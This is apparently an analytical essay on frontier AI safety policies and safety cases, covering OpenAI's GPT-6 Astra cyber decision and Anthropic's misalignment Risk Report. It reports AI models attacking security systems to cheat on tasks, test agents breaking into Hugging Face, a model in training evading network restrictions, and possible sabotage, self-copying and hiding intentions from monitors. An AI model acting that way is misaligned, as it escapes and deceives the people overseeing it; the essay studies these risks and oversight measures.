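Google DeepMind makes a similar argument about security. It recommends RAND's level 4 for a model that can automate the work of any of its AI research teams, but stresses that the whole field would have to adopt it. For a model at its cyber level, it recommends only somewhat more than level 2, partly because it thinks stronger security would probably hinder innovation too much to be worthwhile. That may be a reasonable trade-off, but Google DeepMind is weighing a risk to the public against a burden that would fall largely on itself.

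### Who decides

OpenAI has largely kept its 2023 arrangement, in which the Safety Advisory Group advises and the company's leadership decides, with oversight from the board.

At Anthropic, internal experts draft a risk assessment and other staff look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what the company may develop or release. After deciding, they tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the directors.

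The board and the Trust must approve going ahead if the case for it relies heavily on marginal risk. This extra approval is sensible because a company under commercial pressure will often be tempted to argue that its rivals' models are dangerous anyway.

Google DeepMind can also consider marginal risk when it decides whether to release a model that could help attackers. If another company's public model is equally capable and has weaker protections, Google DeepMind may conclude that its own release would add little danger. This reasoning is sound for a single release, but it gives every other developer a reason to relax its safeguards once one careless developer has published a dangerous model.

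Google DeepMind leaves these decisions to "the appropriate governance function", and the governance section of its framework does not name a person or committee. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the April version, calls that section thin and criticises the framework's reliance on internal judgement.

Anthropic has made a few promises that depend on what its competitors do. If it has, or is about to have, a model past the threshold for automated research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. This promise lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. It also promises to delay if every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument and Anthropic cannot match their protections. It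 has not promised to pause in other situations, though it would "strongly consider" doing so.

### Reporting and revising

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months on its public models and on some that it uses only internally. The report covers the dangers, the test results, the safeguards, the remaining risk, and Anthropic's reasons for thinking the benefits justify that risk. The information must be complete up to a date no more than 30 days before publication.

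A dangerous model might appear between reports. If Anthropic releases a model significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed in public, it must publish a separate analysis. If an internal model poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research, Anthropic has 30 days after recognising the danger to publish one. The public may therefore learn of such a model after employees have been using it for weeks.

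Anthropic can remove sensitive passages from the public version of a report but must disclose the removals. At least 200 employees receive the full text. The policy requires outside review only if a report both covers a model past the automated research threshold and omits information a safety researcher would need to judge the risk. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also ask for a review at any time, and Anthropic says it is working towards making outside review normal practice.

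The reviewers must have relevant expertise and no financial interest in Anthropic, and the Trust must approve them. They receive a nearly complete report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. They can criticise a decision but cannot block it. About once a year, a third party also checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but it does not assess whether Anthropic's judgements were right.

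Outside assessors gained a larger role at OpenAI in November 2026. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire will have access to internal models and other material. METR, for example, will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success.

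Google DeepMind makes a weaker commitment, saying only that it "aims" to share relevant information with the appropriate authorities if one of its models reaches a critical level and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety.

The companies also revise their own rules. Anthropic published five versions between February and July 2026, and its board has to approve every change. Google DeepMind's *The Frontier Safety Framework* lists four versions since May 2024, and the company reviews it at least once a year.

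A revision can correct a real mistake and also make the policy easier to comply with. In 2024 Anthropic found that it had finished a round of tests three days after a three-month deadline. It extended the interval to six months, explaining that the shorter one led to rushed work. The reason is plausible and the delay was harmless, but a company could not have extended a legal deadline on its own.

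### Twelve frameworks and 65 criteria

METR has counted twelve developers with published policies of this kind. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) assessed twelve such policies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries where failures can kill people. The criteria fall into four groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process.

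The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best practice among them on every criterion would have scored 52%. The developers most often lacked numerical limits on risk, capability thresholds at which development would pause, and a systematic search for unidentified risks. OpenAI's halt at the Critical level is at least an attempt to address the lack of pause thresholds.

A score of this kind measures a company's written policy, so a developer could score well by making detailed promises that it does not keep, and a careful developer could score poorly because its document is vague. The score also depends on the criteria, and anyone who doubts that developers can estimate AI risk numerically will be less troubled by missing numerical limits. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have changed their policies since the assessment, so their scores do not describe the current versions.

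### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's first Critical model was GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in the model. It had concluded this the night before, after several days of internal tests and expert assessments.

Version 2 calls for a halt when a model is Critical, until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. But OpenAI had only said that Astra might be Critical, and it did not stop all work on the model. It paused internal activities that did not yet meet stricter security rules, restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, and began monitoring all of Astra's work as an agent, including in training and tests. It also planned to have government agencies and selected AI safety organisations test the model.

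OpenAI had already slowed its work for another reason, a security incident in July. On 18 August, it reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. It restarted that run on 28 August, after introducing new safety and security requirements.

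OpenAI confirmed on 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), that Astra was Critical. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known security flaws into working attacks. Since Astra might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. On this test, Astra did much better than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it also found unknown flaws in a browser and an operating system, both well protected, and turned them into working attacks.

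The definition of Critical refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems", but the published examples covered only a few pieces of software. So OpenAI had to judge whether Astra could do the same in other software, and it chose the more cautious answer.

OpenAI then had to decide whether the safeguards were good enough against the two dangers it had identified, which were criminals using Astra and Astra taking harmful actions without permission. In tests with requests designed to get around its refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of the forbidden ones, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because the rest got past the refusals, OpenAI also relied on programs that screen requests and on stricter rules for suspicious accounts. The post did not include a failure rate for all these layers together.

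To test for unauthorised actions, OpenAI gave the models very hard tasks and an opportunity to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. This is a large improvement, but OpenAI did not state the number of tests, so outsiders cannot calculate an upper limit on Astra's true rate. Astra may also have recognised that it was being tested.

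OpenAI concluded that the safeguards were sufficient for release. It announced this together with the Critical designation, so there was never a time when it had publicly declared Astra Critical and its safeguards inadequate. Some work stopped, and OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release, but the complete halt described in version 2 never had to take effect.

At first, only a small group of testers would have access to Astra for advanced cybersecurity work, followed by participants in Daybreak Blue, an OpenAI programme for people who defend computer systems. Other users would get a more restricted model. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the rollout began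 on 3 September with a limited set of organisations.

Outsiders took part in testing the safeguards, but OpenAI wrote the threshold, judged the evidence and made the decision. The September post did not name the people who decided or report whether the Safety Advisory Group had agreed with them.

### Harm before release

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cyber ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No customer was using the agents, which did not include Astra.

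The incident exposed a gap in the policy. Version 2 required safeguards for a High cyber model before its release and before large-scale internal use, but the harm came from a test. OpenAI had monitored the activities it considered most dangerous, mainly internal use of its frontier models and its largest training runs, but acknowledged in August that it had not monitored every run in which a model used tools. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had left the model unmonitored because it underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

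This is a problem for any policy based on capability thresholds, because a developer has to choose the protections for a test before the test shows how dangerous the model is. OpenAI later concluded that the safeguards it used for public products at the time, which it had not applied to the test, would have prevented the incident.

Google DeepMind's rules for a model at its cyber level have a similar weakness. Google DeepMind requires protection against theft of the weights, but requires deployment safeguards for this danger only before external release, not for internal use or further development. It does assess risky internal uses under its misalignment rules.

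For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI now monitors all reinforcement learning and testing with tools. If an alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power the monitored work uses.

OpenAI announced in August that it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework to cover training and release together. It does not appear to have published a successor to version 2 by mid-November, but it had already changed its practice. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which OpenAI published on 18 November, describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. It also says that OpenAI should train frontier models without live internet access, and that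 the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

These changes came too late to prevent another escape. On 20 September a model in training got around network restrictions and gained limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the November post.

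Eight days after that escape, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be full safety cases, and OpenAI was working on a framework for them. It described full safety cases as a goal for now, because each new level of AI ability brings complexity that makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

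## What a safety case is, and how nuclear power and aviation use it

Full safety cases are still a goal for AI developers, but operators of British nuclear plants have written them since the 1960s. Besides submitting test results, an operator has to explain why they show that the plant is safe, so that other people can look for flaws in the explanation.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

*Safety cases*, a June 2026 guide that Britain's nuclear regulator (ONR) wrote for its inspectors, divides the reasoning in a safety case into claims, evidence and argument. A claim is an assertion that the operator can show to be true with appropriate confidence, for example that reactor fuel will contain its radioactive products during normal operation and foreseeable faults. Evidence consists of the facts that support the claim, such as calculations, test results and operating records. The argument explains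 how the evidence supports the claim, which an ordinary test report does not do.

A safety case also needs a context, which is a description of the system and of how, where and for how long people will use it. It should list its assumptions, meaning anything it relies on without proof.

Here is an invented safety case for a portable electric fan heater:

- Claim: the heater is unlikely enough to start a fire that shops can sell it for use at home.
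  - Context: it stands on the floor of a dry room, plugged straight into a wall socket, for up to ten years.
  - Assumption: the protections work as well after ten years as they do in a new heater.
  - Argument: the designers found three ways in which the heater could start a fire, and it has a protection against each.
    - Claim 1: if someone covers the heater with cloth, it switches off before the cloth can burn.
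      - Argument: a heat sensor opens a relay, which is an electrically controlled switch, well below the temperature at which cotton burns.
      - Evidence: testers covered 50 new heaters with towels, and all of them switched off in time.
    - Claim 2: if the heater falls over, it switches off within two seconds.
      - Argument: a tilt sensor opens the same relay.
      - Evidence: testers knocked over 50 new heaters, and all of them switched off in time.
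    - Claim 3: the power cable does not overheat.
      - Argument: the heater draws about 9 amps, and the cable can safely carry 13.
      - Evidence: testers measured the cable's temperature during a 24-hour run.

An engineer who reads this might remember how relays wear out. The contacts spark a little whenever they interrupt a heavy current, and after enough cycles they can weld together. The thermostat uses the same relay, so the relay could go through tens of thousands of cycles in ten years of ordinary use. Once the contacts have welded, the heater will stay on even if both sensors work perfectly.

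The towel tests are still accurate, but they no longer support claim 1 because the testers used new relays. Claim 2 is no longer supported for the same reason. Claim 3 is still supported, since the cable does not depend on the relay. The main claim depends on all three, so it is no longer supported either, even though nobody has seen a heater catch fire.

Safety engineers call a doubt like this a defeater. The manufacturer could not remove it by testing more new heaters, because those tests would provide no evidence about old ones.

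The manufacturer could add a fuse that melts at a set temperature and cuts the current whatever the relay does, then repeat the towel tests with the relay jammed shut. That would restore claim 1. A heater face down on a carpet might set the carpet alight before the fuse melted, so claim 2 might need a second relay. The manufacturer could instead change the context by telling customers to throw the heater away after two years. This would be cheaper but much less convincing, because people keep heaters longer than that.

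In separate reports, the two sets of tests would have looked like evidence for two independent protections. Writing out the argument shows that both protections depend on the same part.

### What a nuclear safety case contains

Many engineers draw the argument as a diagram. According to Habli, Alexander and Hawkins in *Safety Cases*, the two best-known notations, Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Argument Evidence, came out of 1990s research that built on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's work on informal logic. ONR does not require any particular notation and tells its inspectors not to insist on one.

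A nuclear site's safety case is usually a hierarchy of documents. An overall report sets out the main claims, further reports cover particular buildings and activities, and the analyses, measurements and training records are at the bottom. The safety case should give staff practical instructions, including operating limits, maintenance schedules and emergency plans. For the heater, a claim about the relay might lead to a rule about when to replace it.

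ONR expects the operator to have an adequate safety case before each new stage of a project, from design through construction and operation to decommissioning. Some mistakes are very hard to undo, so before construction starts, for example, there should be confidence that the layout does not rule out safe operation. The earliest version of the safety case is mostly a statement of what the designers intend, and the evidence comes later.

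### From reactors to oil platforms

Habli and colleagues trace safety cases to the nuclear industry of the 1950s. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates their formal introduction in Britain to 1965.

The UK began requiring safety cases for offshore installations after the Piper Alpha disaster. In July 1988, gas leaked and exploded on Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the British part of the North Sea, and 167 people died in the explosions and fire. Workers had started a pump without knowing that others had removed its safety valve for maintenance. Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry, and the UK made the safety case regulations in 1992.

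The alternative to a safety case regime is prescriptive regulation, in which the regulator decides what precautions a company must take. A company can follow every rule and still have an accident that the regulator did not foresee. Under a safety case regime, the company has to find the dangers in its own operation and show that it has controlled them. Paterson's *The Significance of Regulatory Orientation in Occupational Health and Safety Offshore* describes calls, after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster in the Gulf of Mexico, for the United States to replace its prescriptive approach to offshore safety with something closer to the British one.

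### As low as reasonably practicable

A company that writes its own safety case still needs to know how safe is safe enough. In Britain, the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 sets a general standard, requiring employers to protect workers and the public "so far as is reasonably practicable". Regulators also express this as keeping risks as low as reasonably practicable, or ALARP. The Court of Appeal had already set out the test in 1949, in a case about the death of a coal miner. An employer can leave out a precaution only if the money, time or trouble it would take is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove.

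Suppose, with invented figures, that an accident at a plant would kill 10 people, and that a new valve would reduce the annual chance of an accident from two in 10,000 to one in 10,000. Over 20 years, the valve would save 0.02 lives on average. If the operator values preventing a death at £2 million, the benefit is £40,000. A valve that costs £100,000 would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, but two and a half times the benefit is probably not grossly disproportionate, so the operator should expect to have to fit it. If the valve cost £4 million, or 100 times the benefit, the operator could reasonably refuse. The Act does not set an exact ratio.

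*Introduction to Safety Case Presentation*, a set of slides on British nuclear safety cases, explains that engineers usually apply established good practice and standards rather than make this calculation explicitly. The slides also divide risks into three regions: intolerable risks at the top, broadly acceptable risks at the bottom, and a region between them where ALARP matters most. An operator cannot normally justify an intolerable risk by pointing to the cost of reducing it.

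This test can be stricter than a numerical limit. An operator might keep its plant well below every limit and still break the law by not making a cheap improvement. Good practice also changes, so a precaution that was unreasonable in 1990 may be necessary now. The drawback is that the operator usually knows more than the regulator about what a precaution would cost, and has an incentive to exaggerate that cost.

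### Which parts of aviation use safety cases

Some parts of aviation use safety cases, but the process by which authorities approve new airliners mostly works differently.

Air traffic managers write safety cases before making major changes. In 2002, for example, European countries halved the vertical gap between aircraft at most cruising altitudes, from 2,000 feet to 1,000. Eurocontrol, which coordinates European air traffic, had prepared a safety case for the change. The change's safety depended on altimeters, radar, controllers and pilots working together, so approving each piece of equipment separately would not have been enough.

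The British military also uses safety cases for its aircraft. The Military Aviation Authority's manual, *MASSC*, shows how to build a case from claims, arguments and evidence. Feakins and colleagues cite evidence from 2014 that three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in Goal Structuring Notation.

The manufacturer of a new airliner and the aviation authority first settle which requirements apply. The manufacturer then shows that the design complies with each of them, using analysis, inspections, and tests on the ground and in flight. If the authority is satisfied, it issues a type certificate for the design. Some requirements call for elaborate safety analysis, including calculations of how likely catastrophic failures are. But the manufacturer does not have to write an overall argument that an aircraft meeting all the requirements is safe. Habli and colleagues make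 this point about aircraft software, for which manufacturers produce the records set out in the DO-178C standard while the safety argument behind them stays implicit.

Under heater requirements in this style, the relay might have to survive 50,000 cycles. A manufacturer could comply without thinking about welded contacts, because whoever wrote the requirement had learned about them from earlier fires. That works very well for a familiar product, but offers much less protection when a design is so new that nobody has written the right requirement yet.

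### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, 18 months after its safety case was completed. The fire started soon after the aircraft refuelled in mid-air, when leaking fuel touched a hot pipe. All 14 people on board died.

BAE Systems, the manufacturer, drew up the Nimrod aircraft's safety case with a team at the Ministry of Defence, and the defence company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser, according to the official inquiry's report, *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009). The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000. The inquiry called it "a lamentable job from start to finish" (quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance*, London Review of Books).

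Haddon-Cave (2017) gave some of the details in a later speech to nuclear engineers, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*. The safety case left 40% of the risks open or without proper mitigation, including the one that destroyed the aircraft. Fuel was close to pipes at 400 degrees in a bay with no fire suppression system, and the safety case did not deal with this. Nobody who flew or maintained the aircraft at its home base had helped to write the safety case, and very few of those people knew it existed. The people responsible signed it off during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. ONR adds that the full version was accessible from only one computer terminal, at BAE Systems.

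The people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown successfully for 30 years. That record was real evidence, but part of it came from when the aircraft were younger and flew less. By 2006 the fleet was ageing and the RAF was using it heavily, so relying on the record was similar to relying on tests of new heaters. Fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s had not caused alarm, and came to seem normal.

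Haddon-Cave traced the danger to poor design and modifications from the 1960s onwards, and also blamed funding cuts and reorganisation at the ministry. The safety case did not cause the fire, but the review of the aircraft's hazards was the best chance to find the danger, and the finished document gave people false confidence.

Many of these failings were already familiar from the inquiry into the 1999 train collision at Ladbroke Grove in London, which killed 31 people. Lord Cullen, whose earlier inquiry had brought safety cases to the North Sea, led this one too. He heard that railway companies relied too much on consultants to write their safety cases, that auditors tended to follow the paperwork without checking what was happening in practice, and that companies could turn safety cases into an exercise in compliance.

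Haddon-Cave still called safety cases "invaluable" and did not want the ministry to abandon them. He wanted it to write them itself, with help from the people who fly and maintain the aircraft, and to keep them short. He also proposed calling them "risk cases", so that nobody would start by assuming the aircraft was safe. According to Feakins and colleagues, the ministry considered and rejected this proposal. Both the MAA's manual and ONR's guide list the traps he warned about.

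### Nancy Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, objects to the aim of safety cases, not just to poor work on them. *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011) defines a safety case as an argument for why a system is safe. People who set out to show that something is safe tend to notice and trust the evidence that it is, a habit psychologists call confirmation bias. The heater's designers, for instance, had more reason to count their protections than to ask what could disable two of them at once.

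In *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014), a mailing-list discussion among safety engineers, Andrew Rae summarised Leveson's view that reading a safety case can lead regulators, too, to think like the people who wrote it when they should be acting as adversaries.

Some engineers reply that confirmation bias affects every kind of regulation. In the same discussion, Peter Ladkin asked why it did not badly affect the engineers who approve work on civil aircraft for the US aviation authority, if it was such a big problem. His question has been less persuasive since the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. Even if every method suffers from bias, one whose stated purpose is to prove safety could easily suffer more than others.

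Wilkinson, a former British factory inspector who reviewed Leveson's paper, wrote that safety cases came out of a careful and well-regarded inquiry and were not invented to make life easier for industry. That answers a complaint about motives, but a regime with respectable origins can still work badly.

The better replies change how people write and check a safety case. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, accepts that current practice suffers from confirmation bias and from leaving the safety case until after the design is finished. In his method, engineers look for ways the system may be unsafe while they build the argument. They can record each doubt beside the step it threatens, with an answer or a note that they have none. A second team can go further and write a countercase, which argues that the system is unsafe. For example, a team trying to show that the heater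 will start a fire would soon ask what the heater's two sensors have in common.

Independent reviewers can help too, but the Nimrod's safety case was flawed even though it had an independent adviser. A reviewer has to examine the substance of the argument, which takes different skills from writing one, and be willing to disappoint whoever is paying. A regulator that can withhold permission is in a stronger position than a consultant.

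The other remedy is to keep the safety case up to date. ONR normally expects a full review at least every ten years. The operator should check the condition of the plant, compare it with current standards, take account of experience elsewhere, and look ahead at least another ten years. If the review finds a major shortfall, the operator should act immediately, without waiting for the review to finish. Such a review might have saved the Nimrod if someone had asked the maintenance crews about leaks.

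### Whether safety cases work

Leveson also complains that there is little good evidence that safety cases make anything safer. Habli and colleagues, who work on safety cases at the University of York, also call the evidence weak, but they reject some criticisms of safety cases, such as the idea that engineers only ever write them at the end of a project.

Sujan and colleagues examined safety case practices across several industries in 2016 to see whether healthcare providers should adopt them, and pointed out that there had been little testing of the results. In 2017 NASA published a study by Rinehart and colleagues, who collected the claims people make for safety cases. Supporters said, for example, that safety cases were more comprehensive than conventional methods alone, organised information better and made responsibilities clearer. Practitioners were often positive, but the study relied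 on interviews and on earlier publications that contained very little systematic research.

One participant in the mailing-list discussion described a three-year, 50-person project in which the safety case helped the team keep track of its safety work as staff came and went. The participant said the rail authority was delighted with it. This is believable, but it is mostly evidence about organisation and communication, not about accidents.

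*How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists other complaints about safety cases, including that engineers get too little guidance on constructing a good argument, that the benefits depend on the surrounding regulatory culture, and that safety cases express uncertainty poorly. The evidence for prescriptive rules, the main alternative, is not clearly better. In *Goal-Based Safety Standards*, Rae and McDermid (2012) asked whether there were empirical grounds for preferring either prescriptive rules or standards that set goals, and reached no definite conclusion.

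Serious accidents are too rare to show whether countries that require safety cases do better. At the American benchmark of one core-damage accident per 10,000 reactor-years, the world's roughly 400 power reactors would have one about every 25 years. Companies also rarely publish their safety cases, and no company will build the same system twice to compare two methods.

Habli and colleagues suggest comparing three methods on aircraft software: an explicit safety case, a hazard log, and the usual DO-178C records. Researchers would assess how well engineers understood the ways software could contribute to accidents, then count safety incidents over five years. Habli and colleagues hypothesize that a more rigorous argument would make hardly any difference for ordinary wheel-braking software on an aircraft with a pilot, but would reduce incidents for software that steers a pilotless aircraft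 along the ground.

The reasoning is similar to that of a 2007 British defence standard, which called for more argument, evidence and independence as the problem and its solution became less familiar. If that is right, safety cases are most useful where few rules are established, although reviewers there also have the least experience to help them check the argument. Habli and colleagues were unsure whether industry would pay for the study.

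## Safety cases for AI models

Safety cases could be especially useful for frontier AI because the field has few established rules, but they could also be especially hard to check because it has few experienced reviewers. Research on safety cases for AI picked up in 2024, when the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that studies and tests advanced models, made them a research topic. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have added safety cases to their policies, according to Feakins and colleagues.

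Much of the early work consists of sketches, which lay out an argument without most of the evidence. Anthropic published some in 2024 and warned that a full safety case could easily run to hundreds of pages. It doubted that anyone could mathematically guarantee the safety of an AI system in the real world, but it wanted a "clear and checkable argument", ideally one that puts an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe from training or deploying the model.

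### What a safety case adds to a policy

*Safety cases for frontier AI*, by Marie Buhl and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI, explains how a safety case, which is an argument about one system, fits with a policy that governs a whole organisation. A developer could argue that its model is below every capability threshold in its policy, or that it has installed the safeguards the policy calls for. That alone would only show that the developer had followed its own rules. In a safety case, the developer must also explain why following those rules keeps the risk acceptable.

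Suppose a policy sets its threshold at the ability to help people with basic training make a known chemical weapon, and a new model can help only professional chemists. The model is below the threshold, so the policy allows its release. To write a safety case, the developer would also have to consider how many chemists might want such help and how much difference the model would make to them, and explain why the resulting risk is tolerable.

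Buhl and colleagues put the burden of proof on the developer by assuming that a system is unsafe until there is a convincing argument that it is safe. They also think safety cases would let developers write more flexible policies. Nobody can list the right safeguards for a model that does not exist yet, but a policy can require a result, such as safeguards strong enough to prevent unacceptable risk, and a safety case showing that the developer has achieved it. The drawback is that deciding what is "strong enough" requires more judgement than following a list, so much depends on who reviews the argument.

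### Four kinds of argument

Joshua Clymer and colleagues (2024) wrote one of the first papers on safety cases for advanced AI. They distinguish four kinds of argument that a developer could make:

- Inability: the model could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried.
- Control: the model might be dangerous by itself, but the measures around it would stop it from causing a catastrophe.
- Trustworthiness: the model could cause a catastrophe, but it will not, because it behaves as its developers intend.
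- Deference: AI advisers that people have good reason to trust judge that the model is safe.

A developer can combine several kinds of argument in a safety case, for example by arguing that a model is unable to help with biological weapons and that safeguards will stop it from helping with cyberattacks. If the case relies on the judgment of AI advisers that the model is safe, somebody first has to show that the advisers are trustworthy.

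*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) makes a trustworthiness argument. It concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and could sabotage the work, for instance by producing false results. The developer trains the agent through debates in which another very capable system points out flaws in its answers, which is meant to teach it honesty. Training continues while the agent is in use, to keep it honest. The argument also requires some assurance that the agent tried enough kinds of behaviour in training, because the debates cannot correct a form of dishonesty that never appeared in them.

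An inability argument needs none of this, because a model that cannot cause the harm is safe whatever it would choose to do.

### The inability argument, premise by premise

Buhl and colleagues sketch an inability argument for a hypothetical model that anyone with a free online account can use. The argument is meant to show that the model has less than a one in 10 million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. They stress that the sketch is only an illustration and might not be sound even for models of the near future.

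For a single danger, a cyberattack that kills at least 1,000 people, the argument could go like this:

1. The developer has found every way in which the model could bring about such an attack.
2. Each of them requires at least one ability on the developer's list, such as finding unknown flaws in well-protected software.
3. A model that had one of these abilities would pass the developer's test for it.
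4. The testers saw the best the model can do. They gave it good tools and enough time, and it was not holding back.
5. The model failed every test.
6. The model will not gain any of the missing abilities while the safety case is in force.

If all six premises are true, the model cannot cause the attack. The developer could support premise 1 with an externally reviewed study of possible dangers, and premise 2 by consulting experts. Test reports, and a report from outside testers who tried to draw out dangerous behaviour, would support premises 3 to 5. For premise 6, the developer would forecast how much the model could improve through better prompts, better tools and further training. Buhl and colleagues include a margin for a year of improvements in prompts and tools, and for some additional training. Once improvements use up this margin, the developer has to write a new safety case.

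Test scores are direct evidence only for premise 5. Feakins and colleagues found a published template in which the claim that a system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" rests directly on evidence, with no argument in between. They object that this leaves out a basic part of a safety case. The omission matters because a reader cannot tell why a system that fails those particular tests should be considered harmless.

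The target of one in 10 million is also very demanding. If a reviewer is 99% sure of each of the six premises, and her doubts about them are independent, she should be about 94% sure that all six are true. If one is false, the argument no longer rules out a catastrophe, though a catastrophe is still far from certain. To conclude that the total risk is below one in 10 million per year, she would have to believe that the chance of such an attack is less than about one in 600,000 per year even if a premise is false, and none of the tests measures that chance.

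For a weak model, though, an inability argument is convincing without any such calculation. A chess program, for example, clearly cannot attack a hospital. Inability arguments are also unusually robust because they do not depend on the model refusing requests. They still hold if someone gets around the model's refusals or steals its weights, unless the thief can train the missing ability into the model.

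### How GPT-6 Astra outgrew the argument

The inability argument works only for a limited time. Developers are trying to build more capable models, so premise 5 eventually becomes false, and better safeguards cannot make it true again.

OpenAI could no longer use an inability argument for Critical-level cyberattacks in August 2026, when it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. The company did not confirm that rating until September, but an inability argument requires a developer to be confident that a model lacks the ability, so serious doubt is enough to defeat it.

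After losing the argument, OpenAI had to hold back a significant number of training and testing jobs until they met its strictest security standard. Meeting that standard was costly and delayed the company's research, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). A developer in this position has a strong incentive to read an ambiguous test as showing that the model lacks the tested capability, since it can then carry on as before. OpenAI chose the more cautious reading, but the decision was made by the same people who would bear the delay.

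OpenAI could no longer argue that Astra was unable to cause harm, so it had to argue that its safeguards would stop criminals and that Astra would not take harmful actions by itself. These arguments from control and trustworthiness are harder to make than an argument from inability, because the developer has to show that a dangerous event is rare among an enormous number of uses, including some by people trying to cause it.

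### Anthropic's Risk Report as an argument

Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 is a real document to compare with these sketches. It was published on 14 August and covers the period up to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Its section on misalignment covers Mythos 5 and an internal model, called Model 2, that was slightly more capable overall. Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings was low, up from very low in February.

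The argument starts with eight ways in which a misaligned model could raise the risk of a later disaster. It might, for example, do safety research badly on purpose, hide weaknesses in computer code, corrupt the training data of future models, copy itself to outside computers, or undermine decisions in a major government. Anthropic then considers three types of misalignment that could lead to these harms:

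- misalignment it already knows about;
- severe misalignment that it has not noticed and that shows up in a wide range of situations, which it calls pervasive;
- severe misalignment that it has not noticed and that appears only in particular situations.

For each type of misalignment, it combines how likely the misalignment is, how much harm it would do, and how likely Anthropic is to fail to prevent that harm.

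Eight claims support the conclusion. Claim 1 is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight that Anthropic relies on. The other seven are as follows:

| Claim | Anthropic's main reasons |
|---|---|
| 2. Known misalignment has a low expected harm | The examples so far are concerning but not catastrophic, and Anthropic has seen no sign of hidden misalignment |
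| 3. Unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | Earlier models with similar training did not show it; models that Anthropic deliberately made misaligned were easy to spot; such behaviour would probably appear before release; Anthropic has stress-tested its alignment process |
| 4. Unknown, severe misalignment in particular situations has a low expected harm | Weaker versions of the reasons for claim 3; present models could not get every step of a catastrophe right |
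| 5. Anthropic would probably prevent catastrophe from known misalignment or from misalignment in particular situations | A model would probably make several attempts, monitoring would probably catch at least one, and staff would then step in |
| 6. Anthropic would be somewhat likely to prevent catastrophe from unknown pervasive misalignment | Anthropic is not confident here and relies more on claim 3 |
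| 7. The eight ways cover the dangers well enough | Anthropic thought carefully about what could go wrong, and has a case for each of them |
| 8. Deliberately created misalignment poses a low risk | It would be hard to put a capable hidden flaw into a model without detection, and few people would have a motive |

A reader can follow this argument and disagree with particular steps. Anthropic is least sure of claim 6, which it considers only "somewhat" likely, so the conclusion about pervasive misalignment depends mostly on claim 3.

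Claim 3 depends in turn on claim 1. Anthropic did not see severe misalignment in its earlier models, but this is reassuring only if it would have detected any that existed. The same applies to the absence of evidence behind claims 2 and 4, and claim 5 assumes that monitoring works. If a model could hide its intentions, all of these claims would be weaker. Similarly, the fan heater's two protections looked independent, but both depended on the relay working.

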